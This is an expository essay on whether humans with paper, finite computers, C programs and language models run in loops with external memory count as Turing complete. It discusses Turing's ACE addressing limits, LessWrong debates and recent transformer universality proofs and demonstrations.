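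Requiring the operator to do only finite-state work rules out almost nothing, because a Turing machine's control is finite too. With unlimited paper, an operator who has memorised a universal machine's table would make any system look universal. The restriction has to apply to the operator and the storage together. An operator who only carries a transducer's output back to its input and looks for an H meets this restriction, because the string would never change if the transducer merely copied its input.

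The encoding can conceal a table in the same way. Suppose a system returns every message unchanged. An operator with an unlimited tape sends it the current state and the scanned symbol, gets the same message back, and looks it up in a key that gives what to write, which way to move and which state comes next. The key is the machine's entire table, though the operator might think of it as a code for understanding the system's replies.

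## Finite paper, finite lives and unbounded storage

Real storage is always finite, whoever uses it. The blogger niplav (2024) objects to the common claim that humans are Turing machines because people lack the infinite memory that a tape provides, so strictly speaking they are only finite automata. The objection is aimed partly at the physicist David Deutsch, who said in an interview that our brains are Turing-complete hardware and that we can augment their speed and memory as much as we need. Niplav writes that people who hold this view tend to retreat, when pressed, to the claim that a human could in principle execute any algorithm, given enough time, pen and paper.

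But pens and paper are finite too. In *Can a finite physical device be Turing equivalent?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Noosphere89 (2025) argued that an ordinary computer still counts as Turing complete. Two commenters disagreed. jbash pointed out that nobody can buy unlimited tape. Time and energy also run out, and machines wear out. β-redex argued that a computer with *n* bits of storage in total has only 2ⁿ states, so within 2ⁿ steps it must either halt or start repeating itself. β-redex concluded that if we can only ever use a finite number of atoms, nobody can build a Turing-complete computer in our universe.

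### The same rules with more paper

Noosphere89 accepted the arithmetic but thought it was beside the point. He or she replied, drawing largely on an essay from the blog Life Is Computation, that Turing completeness is a conditional claim that the same code would still work on larger problems if the system had more memory and time.

Wells's machine for matching brackets, for example, can handle ten brackets or ten million with its three states. If the paper runs out halfway, the machine needs only another sheet. But someone who counts open brackets in their head would, beyond some number, need a new state of mind for each extra bracket, which amounts to a new table.

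The essay also points out that a finite automaton is as much an idealisation as a Turing machine. An automaton with two states can determine whether the number of marks in a row is odd or even, however long the row. No real device can do that for rows of every length, because on a long enough row it will break down or lose power. So if practical limits prevent a laptop from being a Turing machine, they also prevent it from being a finite automaton. This seems right, since anyone who calls a laptop a finite automaton is already ignoring some of its limits.

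### Whether the condition is about the rules or the thing

jbash was happy to call the programming language Lisp Turing complete, but not any Lisp system running on a real computer. A program that keeps adding items to a list will eventually crash, and then the computer is no longer doing what the language requires.

We hardly need a conditional for the rules alone, because the instruction to move one square to the right applies to every square, and in mathematics there is always another square. For a physical thing, the conditional is a claim about how it would behave in circumstances that haven't arisen, like the claim that a dry lump of sugar would dissolve in water. The conditional can be true or false of a finite object, depending on whether the object, as it stands, could use more storage. The person at the desk could, since using the thousandth sheet takes no ability that using the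 first didn't.

Casares (2012), in *Proof of Church's Thesis*, calls everything in a Turing machine except its tape the "processor". A universal machine's processor with a finite tape is not universal, because some computations will fail that would succeed with a longer tape. But any computation that halts on the short tape would run identically on an endless one. Casares suggests that people calculate with a universal machine's processor and a limited tape. The evidence is that they can follow any algorithm for a while, and so can check any small enough part of any computation.

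The conditional becomes empty if we may add whatever we like. According to niplav, a tulip could execute arbitrary programs if someone arranged its surroundings so that it grew in the right directions and knocked over the right objects. One could object that this arrangement does everything for the tulip, but niplav replies that we also put the human in a room with unlimited pens and paper, and that the difference is only one of degree. That underrates the difference, because the human's paper is blank and will do for any job. The tulip's surroundings would have to contain something equivalent to a universal machine's table, and then a falling stick could probably replace the tulip.

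### Storage that a machine cannot reach

Adding storage doesn't always help, even in theory. In his 1948 report, Turing asked whether the ACE, the electronic computer he had designed for the National Physical Laboratory, would be universal if its memory were unlimited. The ACE found items in its memory by their addresses, and each address was nine binary digits long, enough to distinguish 2⁹ = 512 places. With a larger memory, the machine would have had no way to refer to anything beyond those 512 places.

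Turing considered dividing the larger memory into blocks, each small enough for nine-digit addresses, and switching between them. A small central part of the memory, holding the most basic instructions, would always stay connected. The machine would also need to keep a number showing which block was in use. As the memory grew, this number would become too long for one of the machine's 32-digit words, and eventually too long for the central part. The machine could set aside a block to hold the number, and later a series of blocks, but then it would have to store the length of the series, which could also grow without limit. Repeating this method would always leave another number of indefinite size to store. The only solution Turing saw was "to introduce a 'tape'".

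In practice the trick would work well. If each of the 512 places in a block held a 32-digit word, one block could store a number 16,384 binary digits long, enough to count far more blocks than the universe has atoms. But Turing was asking about unlimited memory, for which no fixed number of digits is enough. He had not proved a formal theorem, and he didn't think one would be very satisfying. Once the ACE had a tape, a proof could ignore its other memory, leaving just an ordinary universal machine with some complications.

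So Casares is too quick to treat an ordinary computer's processor as a universal machine that lacks only tape. jbash gave the example of the 6502, a chip used in many early home computers. Its addresses are 16 bits long, so it can refer to only 65,536 bytes. Some manufacturers added memory by switching between blocks of it, much as Turing had suggested, but the number of blocks was always fixed.

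The programming language C has a similar limit. Its programs use pointers, which are memory addresses, and each implementation must give them a fixed size. *Is C actually Turing-complete?*, a question on a computer science forum, explains that this size can be as large as we like. For any particular Turing machine that halts, some pointer size is large enough for a C program to imitate it, but no single size is large enough for all such machines. Krebbers and Wiedijk, in *Subtleties of the ANSI/ISO C standard*, argue that the standard therefore rules out Turing-complete implementations. The blogger fanf estimates that C's abstract machine typically has about 2 to the power 2⁶⁴ states, which is still a finite number.

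It is less clear whether C passes the test of working with more memory and unchanged rules. A programmer can often recompile the same program text for a machine with longer pointers, but this changes both the compiled instructions and the machine that runs them. By contrast, someone who adds a sheet of paper to a Turing machine's tape changes nothing else.

fanf's own view is that C is definitely Turing complete if we include its standard library for reading and writing files. A program that uses a file is like Turing's original model, a finite machine working on unlimited storage outside itself. It can ask to move one place forward or back from wherever it is, so it doesn't need a pointer long enough to describe the position.

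### Moving one square at a time

The tape solves the problem because "one square to the right" is the same short instruction everywhere. A person following it doesn't need to store the number of the square they are on, whether it is the tenth or the billionth, because the place where they are looking marks their position.

A person can also cope with long addresses, as Turing's example of theorem numbers shows. He said that theorem numbers rarely go above 1000, and these ordinary numbers are like addresses of fixed length. Theorem 157767733443477 is like an address that is too long to fit. A reader can still find the theorem by comparing numbers one figure at a time, using pencil ticks to keep track. A person with paper can therefore use addresses of any length, as long as the addresses are on the paper and the person works through them in small steps, whereas an ACE instruction had to contain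 the whole address at once.

Instead of a strip of paper, the person could use two piles, with the current sheet between them. The piles act as stacks, and the essay that Noosphere89 shared mentions that a Turing machine is equivalent to a finite machine with two stacks that can each grow without limit. To move right, the person puts the current sheet on top of the left-hand pile and takes the top sheet from the right-hand pile, or a blank one if that pile is empty. To move left, they do the reverse. They don't have to number the sheets or know how many there are.

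### An argument about tape and addresses

A week after defending finite computers, Noosphere89 denied that language models are Turing complete. *Superintelligence's goals are likely to be random* (Samin, 2025) had included the claim, in a background section for newcomers, that they are Turing complete and can implement any algorithm. Noosphere89 cited an argument by another LessWrong user, Lucius Bushnaq, that the models attach a code to each piece of text marking its position and eventually run out of distinct codes.

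Samin replied that it was completely irrelevant that physical devices can't run an arbitrarily long tape, and that the important question was whether language models would be able to do anything people can. "Humans are not Turing-complete in some narrow sense," Samin wrote, but this doesn't stop us from being generally intelligent.

Noosphere89 answered that the length of the tape was not the issue. Even with unlimited resources, a model couldn't imitate an unlimited tape, because it would run out of position codes. Noosphere89 guessed that humans with unlimited resources could solve any computable problem without a change to their "code", and said nobody had proved that they couldn't. Samin replied that a large enough tape, or a brain enlarged at its present density, would collapse into a black hole. Samin added that a neural network can approximate any set of inputs and outputs in a single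 pass, without imitating a tape.

Noosphere89 was right that a shortage of tape and a shortage of addresses are different defects. We can remove the first by imagining more tape, but the shortage of addresses remains, as it did for the ACE. Samin's point about approximation doesn't remove it either, because covering a larger set of inputs may require a larger network. That changes the rules, like giving the person who counts brackets more states of mind.

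However, the addressing objection relies on a fixed amount of space for position codes. In the debate about finite computers a week earlier, Noosphere89 had quoted a passage about language models that treats the precision of a model's numbers as an implementation detail, which we may increase whenever a computation needs it. If that is legitimate, lengthening the position codes might be too. We could then ask whether the result is still the same model, which is much like the question about C programs and longer pointers.

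Samin was also right that the dispute has little to do with how capable the models are. Bushnaq himself thought the available memory was good enough, since it grows exponentially with the width of the model and real computers don't have infinite memory either.

Turing's analysis already supports the guess about humans if the resources we imagine adding are paper and time. If we imagine adding brain tissue, we would also need to know how the person could find what the new tissue stored, and a brain might have the same difficulty with addresses as the ACE.

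### How many steps anyone can take

In his 1948 report, Turing also estimated two limits on how long a real computation could be. The first comes from random thermal disturbances in a machine that stores its data as electric charges. These would very rarely cause the machine to misread a charge, but he calculated that an error would be virtually certain in a job of more than 10 to the power 10¹⁷ steps.

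His more practical limit was about 10²⁰ steps. He assumed that light must have time to travel at least a centimetre between steps, and that nobody would wait more than a hundred years for an answer. Light travels about 3 × 10¹⁰ centimetres a second, and a century has about 3 × 10⁹ seconds, so the limit is roughly 10²⁰. It applies to steps taken one after another. The fastest supercomputers now do more than 10¹⁸ operations a second by doing many at once, so they can do 10²⁰ in under two minutes.

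Turing expected storage to have a similar limit, in which case an address would never need more than twenty decimal digits. Fixed-length addresses prevent the ACE from being universal in theory, but this estimate shows why they are sensible in practice. The 64-bit addresses common today can distinguish about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ places, not far short of the 10²⁰ that twenty decimal digits allow.

A person is much slower. Someone who applied one table entry a second for a hundred years, without sleeping, would complete about three billion steps, enough to run the five-state busy beaver about 67 times. Other people could carry on after the first died, as in Turing's version, in which the worker leaves notes of instructions, but they couldn't speed up the work, because no step can begin until the one before it is finished. At one step a second, 10²⁰ steps would take about three trillion years.

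The universe also limits how much anyone can compute. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Unphysically large finite computer*, guesses that by being clever we might get 10¹⁰⁰ computations out of it. In 2022 Pavel Kropitz found a six-state machine that eventually halts, but only after more steps than a tower of fifteen 10s, each the exponent of the one below. Its table has twelve entries and would fit on the same card as the two-state machine's. A person with enough paper and time would finish the run, but no number of people could finish it before the universe ends.

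niplav finds the idealised claim much less interesting in a finite universe. Even if a human with pen and paper could execute every algorithm in principle, almost all computable strings are out of our reach. niplav would prefer a weaker notion of generality that humans satisfy and most other physical systems don't, but doesn't know of anyone who has formulated one.

Turing completeness also doesn't show how quickly a task becomes impractical. Suppose a method has to try every way of ticking or not ticking *n* boxes, which takes 2ⁿ steps. It could handle 66 boxes within Turing's limit and only 332 within Yudkowsky's, which is 10⁸⁰ times larger. A method that takes *n*² steps could handle ten billion boxes within Turing's limit. In theory, a person with unlimited paper and time can use either method for any number of boxes.

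The idealisation is more informative about what people can't do than about what they can. If no Turing machine can solve every case of a problem, even with unlimited tape, then no set of rules would let a person solve every case, even if the paper never ran out. A person may still solve many particular cases, and a big enough table could list the answers to any finite number of them.

β-redex, who denied that anyone could build a Turing-complete computer, still wanted to know why the theory describes real ones so well. Part of the answer, β-redex suggested, is that most real problems fit comfortably into finite memory, and that it is usually easy to predict which ones won't. Noosphere89 added that it is very useful to have code that still works after someone buys more memory. A programmer who writes a bracket checker doesn't have to know how much memory the customer's computer has.

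## Language models run in a loop

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, a neural network with fixed weights does a limited amount of arithmetic on the text so far and gives every possible next token a score. An ordinary program around the network then picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again. The network can take in only a limited length of text, called its context window. The network is therefore much like Turing's desultory worker, who looked at a small part of the paper, took one step and left.

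Nearly all of these models use a transformer, a network that relates each position in the text to earlier ones. One pass through the network always finishes, and something outside it feeds the output back in, which raises the same question as the person with pencil and paper. In *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, Schuurmans (2023) pointed out that a model with a maximum input length, whose output depends only on that input, is equivalent to a finite automaton, and then asked whether adding a loop and a memory to an existing model could remove this limit.

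### A model with an external memory

Schuurmans used Google's Flan-U-PaLM 540B without changing its 540 billion weights. The model's task was to simulate one of Neary and Woods's small universal machines, which has fifteen states and two symbols.

The external memory pairs names with contents. Each tape square has its number as a name and a 0 or 1 as its contents. Other entries hold the position of the scanned square, a prompt for each of the fifteen states, and the prompt to use next. The prompt for state A begins with a long series of worked examples. In terse programming notation, it then says that the result is to write 0, move right and go to B, but that if the scanned symbol is 1 the result is to write 1, move right and stay in A. Finally it asks for the result. One step of the machine goes like this:

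1. The loop fetches the current prompt from memory.
2. A parser, which finds and replaces patterns in text, puts the scanned symbol into the prompt.
3. The model returns one of the two instructions.
4. The parser carries out the instruction. It changes the symbol in memory, adds 1 to the position or subtracts 1 from it, and makes the next state's prompt the current one.

The prompts work like the notes that Turing's worker leaves for the next sitting. The model only has to output the name of the next prompt, and the parser fetches the text, so no prompt has to contain the full text of another.

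The model never receives the position or the rest of the tape, so it can be given only 29 different prompts. Each state has two, one for each symbol, except for a single state whose instruction is the same for both. Schuurmans ran all 29 with the model set to always choose its highest-scoring token, and every answer was right. A run of any length will therefore be correct, provided that the same prompt always produces the same answer.

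The model does very little at each step, since both possible instructions are already in the prompt. The parser manages the tape and the position, which can grow without limit, so the model never has to handle a long address. Schuurmans restricted the parser to work that a finite automaton could do, to make sure that universality didn't come from the parser alone. We can check this with the replacement test, by replacing the model with something that always returns the first instruction in the prompt. Starting in A, the machine then cycles through the same six states and four squares forever. The model is therefore necessary, although a one-line program that checked whether a digit was 1 would work just as well.

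Even this small task was difficult for language models in 2023. Several other models failed, and Schuurmans could not get reliable answers to "if, then, else" conditions, so the prompts use only "if, then". A universal machine with six states and four symbols would have needed three conditions per state. Schuurmans got it to work only by adding states, which made the construction much harder to follow.

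### A model that extends its own text

A year later, Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini objected in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024) that the parsers in the earlier work had done some of the computing. Their version used Gemini 1.5 Pro, another Google model, without a dictionary or parser, and the text itself served as storage.

A language model normally adds its next token directly after the text it has just processed. In this version, the model adds its output to the end of a sequence that may be much longer than its window, and the window then moves forward one symbol. The result is a Lag system, a kind of machine Hao Wang described in 1963. A Lag system reads the first few symbols of a string, adds one or more symbols to the end according to a rule, deletes the first symbol and repeats.

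The window here is two symbols wide. The machine's tape is circular, with each symbol leaving the front of the string and rejoining at the back. Each symbol combines what is on its square, the machine's state if that square is being scanned, and a marker that helps to move the scan. Each rule rewrites a symbol according to the one that follows it, so information passes easily to the left. To reach the square on the right, it has to go nearly all the way round the circle repeatedly. For a string of *n* symbols, a move to the left takes 2*n* calls to the model, and a move to the right takes *n*(*n* − 1)² + 3*n*. With ten symbols, that is 20 calls for a move to the left and 840 for a move to the right. With a hundred, it is 200 and 980,400.

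For the same fifteen-state machine, this method produces 2,027 rules over 262 symbols. All but sixteen rules add one symbol for the one the system deletes. The other sixteen add two, and apply when the scan reaches the end of the tape and needs a new blank square. Without them the string could never grow, and the system would be only a linear bounded automaton. The model therefore has to be able to produce more than one symbol per window, continuing until it produces a signal to stop.

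A single prompt contains all the rules, and the loop adds the two symbols in the window to the end of it. The model has to find the rule for that pair and write out its right-hand side. After experimenting with the prompt, Schuurmans and colleagues tested each of the 2,027 rules, again with settings meant to make the output fully predictable. The model applied all of them correctly.

| | 2023 | 2024 |
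|---|---|---|
| Model | Flan-U-PaLM 540B | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
| What the model does | Chooses between two instructions in the prompt | Finds one of 2,027 rules in the prompt and applies it |
| What the parser does | Reads and changes the memory, updates the position | There is no parser |
| What the loop does | Fetches prompts and stops at "halt" | Stores the string, moves the window, adds the output to the end and stops at a halt symbol |
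| Checks | 29 prompts | 2,027 rules |

In the later version, the model does more of the computation and the loop does less. But the claim that the model computes "without external intervention" is generous. It reads two symbols of the string at a time, so it still needs an external memory to store the rest, though a simpler one than before.

Both checks also depend on the model giving the same answer every time. If its answers could vary and it made an error once in a thousand calls, it would still have about a 13% chance of passing all 2,027 tests, but less than an even chance of completing a single move to the right on a string of ten symbols.

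### What the theorems hold fixed

People who say that language models are Turing complete may mean any of these:

- Some transformer exists, with weights that a mathematician has chosen for the purpose, that can run any program.
- A particular trained model can follow the rules of a universal machine.
- A product that people actually use, with its fixed context window and the software around it, can compute anything computable.

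The two demonstrations are about trained models, while most of the theorems are about whether a suitable transformer exists. These theorems differ in what can grow as the computation gets longer.

Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Ask, and it shall be given* that one transformer of fixed size can compute every computable function if it has the right prompt. The prompt is a program for a machine with two tapes, with instructions to move, write or jump, much like the directions for Post's worker. The transformer writes out a record of the program's execution and works out the current state from that record. Qiu and colleagues limited the time for encoding the input and decoding the answer to an amount proportional to their length. Many functions take longer than that to compute, so for those the encoding and decoding can't be producing the answer on their own. However, the numbers inside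 the transformer need more digits as the input and the running time grow.

Li and Wang (2025), in *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete*, removed that requirement. Their transformer keeps the same number of weights and the same precision, and only the context window grows. It has a single layer, which combines the oldest token in the window with the newest to produce the next one. The window acts as a queue that holds the tape, so its length depends on how much tape the computation uses, not on how long it runs. Li and Wang proved that, for windows at least as long as the input, these transformers can decide exactly the problems a Turing machine can decide with tape proportional to the window.

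Lengthening the window also requires a change to the code for positions. The network has to recognise the oldest token by its distance from the newest, so someone must use an explicit formula to adjust that code whenever the window gets longer. This is a mild case of the addressing problem that Turing found in the ACE, but lengthening the window still comes close to adding paper without changing the rules.

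The construction was also slow, since each step of the Turing machine took a number of tokens proportional to the length of the tape. *Efficient Turing Machine Simulation with Transformers* (Li and Wang, 2025) reduced this number to the length raised to any small power, using a larger network. With a power of 0.1 and a tape of a million squares, each step takes about four tokens instead of a million, ignoring constant factors.

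Both of the constructions just described for fixed-size transformers, like many earlier ones, simplify attention by letting the transformer attend only to the positions with the highest score. Real models use a function called softmax, which spreads attention over all positions. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) proves universality for softmax transformers of a kind that can learn from short inputs and then handle longer ones. For arbitrary inputs, the proof requires the transformer to use the distances between positions. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) shows that the precision needs to grow only with the logarithm of the logarithm of the running time, which is about six for 10²⁰ steps.

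The loop can also be inside the network. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, studies a transformer that repeatedly applies the same block of layers to its own internal numbers instead of reading back text it has written. It gains one position of storage with each pass. Its weights have constant precision, but the proof assumes that its internal numbers are exact fractions.

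*On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (Qiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proves that a single transformer with finite precision is not Turing complete. Its conclusion differs from the results above because it fixes the precision of the position codes too. In the sum 1 + 1 + 1 and so on, for example, every extra 1 changes the correct answer. As the sum gets longer, rounding makes the position codes repeat and turns very small attention values into zero, so the transformer can't give the right answer for every length. Even with unlimited precision, the effect of changing one token shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the length of the input, so the transformer can't keep a fixed margin between the right token and the next best.

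Qiao and colleagues then prove that an agent can do what the single transformer can't. Their agent has a memory, one transformer that decides whether to continue, another that carries out a step, and simple tools that move text between them. One transformer with suitable prompts can fill both roles. Each cycle reproduces one step of a Turing machine, which makes the agent very similar to Schuurmans's 2023 arrangement.

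### Products with a fixed window

A deployed model's window length and numerical precision stay fixed even when it receives a harder problem. Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, argue that proofs which let these grow describe a family of models, one for each input length. They say such proofs give useful bounds on resources but don't show that any fixed system is Turing complete.

Cui and colleagues define a system to include the network, the rule for picking tokens and the "context manager", which decides what to put in the window when the text no longer fits. What the system can compute depends heavily on the context manager. Some coding tools, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI, have a command that replaces earlier text with a summary. Cui and colleagues show that a system which only summarises has a constant amount of storage however long it runs, so it is a finite automaton.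 If the manager instead adds each new token to the end of a long sequence and moves the window along, the system can use storage proportional to the input, as in the 2024 demonstration without its sixteen special rules. With more elaborate managers, the system can be Turing complete.

A manager may also be so powerful that the result doesn't depend on the network. If the manager can run Python programs, the system is Turing complete whatever the network does, so it fails the replacement test. We can't say whether a chatbot is Turing complete until we know what its software does when the window is full.

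### Applying rules many times

Real models also make mistakes. To measure how often, Qiao and colleagues gave three models 1,300 arithmetic expressions, each with one to thirty operations. In one setting, the model received the whole expression and could write out its reasoning before answering. In the other, it worked as an agent. One call chose the next operation, another calculated the result, and a tool put it back into the expression. The tool did no arithmetic and gave no feedback on whether the answer was right.

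With thirty operations, the agents did better than the single calls by 23 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B, 18 for Qwen3 8B and 35 for GLM-4.5-Air. On short expressions, the agent was sometimes no better, or even worse, because it makes more calls and any one of them can spoil the answer. These are the results for GLM-4.5-Air over all the expressions:

| | Single call | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong format or unfinished answer | 11 | 90 |
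| Wrong order of operations or wrong arithmetic | 341 | 126 |
| Total errors | 352 | 216 |
| Correct answers | 72.9% | 83.4% |

The loop helped because each call had less to do, but errors remained. Of the agent's 126 mathematical failures, 60 came from choosing the wrong operation and 66 from miscalculating. Such errors build up quickly, so a model that gets 99% of steps right will complete thirty steps without a mistake about 74% of the time, but a thousand steps only about once in 23,000 attempts.

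Qiao and colleagues present the experiment as a proof of concept. The three models are small or medium-sized and well behind the best of 2026, so their results are weak evidence of what the best models can do. Thirty operations is also a very short computation compared with the five-state busy beaver's run.

### What universality says about reasoning

In the online discussion about Turing completeness mentioned earlier, vidarh used universality against people who dismiss language models as "just" next-token predictors. Vidarh argued that a model in a loop is Turing complete, and that there is no evidence that people can compute anything a Turing machine can't. If the brain is Turing complete and can't compute anything more, then at least one Turing-complete system reasons, and we can't rule out that another, such as a language model, could be made to reason too. Vidarh accepted that this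 might take a very long time or need much better designs.

This refutes one version of the sceptical claim, that writing one token at a time makes reasoning impossible. If any program can reason, a universal system with enough storage can run that program and produce its output token by token. But the reasoning would then come mostly from the program. When Turing's operator played chess by working a paper machine, the quality of the moves came from the rules, and the same would be true of a model that only looked up rules in its prompt. A sceptic can accept every theorem about universality and still think that today's models have learned shallow habits. To settle that disagreement, we have to look at how the models handle problems nobody has given them a program for.

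Another commenter, trashtester, agreed that a looped model is Turing complete but thought this was irrelevant. If a model does 10¹² arithmetic operations per token and needs a thousand tokens to work out one multiplication, it uses 10¹⁵ operations to do a single one. Two systems can both be universal even if each is a million times faster than the other at some tasks, and in practice we would never use one in place of the other. Trashtester also thought that a system must follow instructions accurately to count as Turing complete, and that a newborn baby's brain can't do this, although it learns very well.

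Vidarh replied that a universal system doesn't have to do everything by imitating a Turing machine and can take any shortcut available. The same is true of people, who rarely add numbers by following a table of states. A model with access to Python can also avoid multiplying in text, but then Python does the multiplication. When a model solves problems by writing more text, the cost can rise steeply. Garrison reports that in 2024 OpenAI's o3 solved 82.8% of a set of 400 visual puzzles for $6,677, and 91.5% in a mode that cost about $1.15 million, roughly 170 times as much.

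Trashtester seems right that speed and reliability determine what a system can do in practice. It's less clear that the demonstrations are trivial, because many tables never become universal in any loop, and the trained models could carry out a table that someone had just written into the prompt. In that respect, the models are closer to Turing's disciplined man, who can follow any instructions, than to a machine with one table built in.

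Still, universality requires little of a model. Schuurmans and colleagues point out that even a 4-gram model, which predicts each symbol by looking up the previous three in a table, can simulate any Turing machine in the same kind of loop. For the fifteen-state machine, a table of 2,027 entries would do exactly what Gemini did, but this would not be evidence that the table can reason.

Part of the dispute comes from comparing systems that have external storage with systems that don't. Pollock draws on Hutchins to argue that people with paper are Turing machines and people alone are not. By the same standard, a network with a loop and growing storage may be universal, while the network by itself is not. It is therefore unfair to compare a person who has a notebook with a network that has only its context window, or a brain alone with an agent that can write files.

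Schuurmans and colleagues end with a conjecture they admit is extreme. They suggest that a language model with random weights is almost certainly a universal computer before any training, so an untrained model that produces gibberish would already have all the computational power of a trained one. Learning to predict human text would only make its behaviour understandable to us. They haven't been able to prove or disprove the conjecture.
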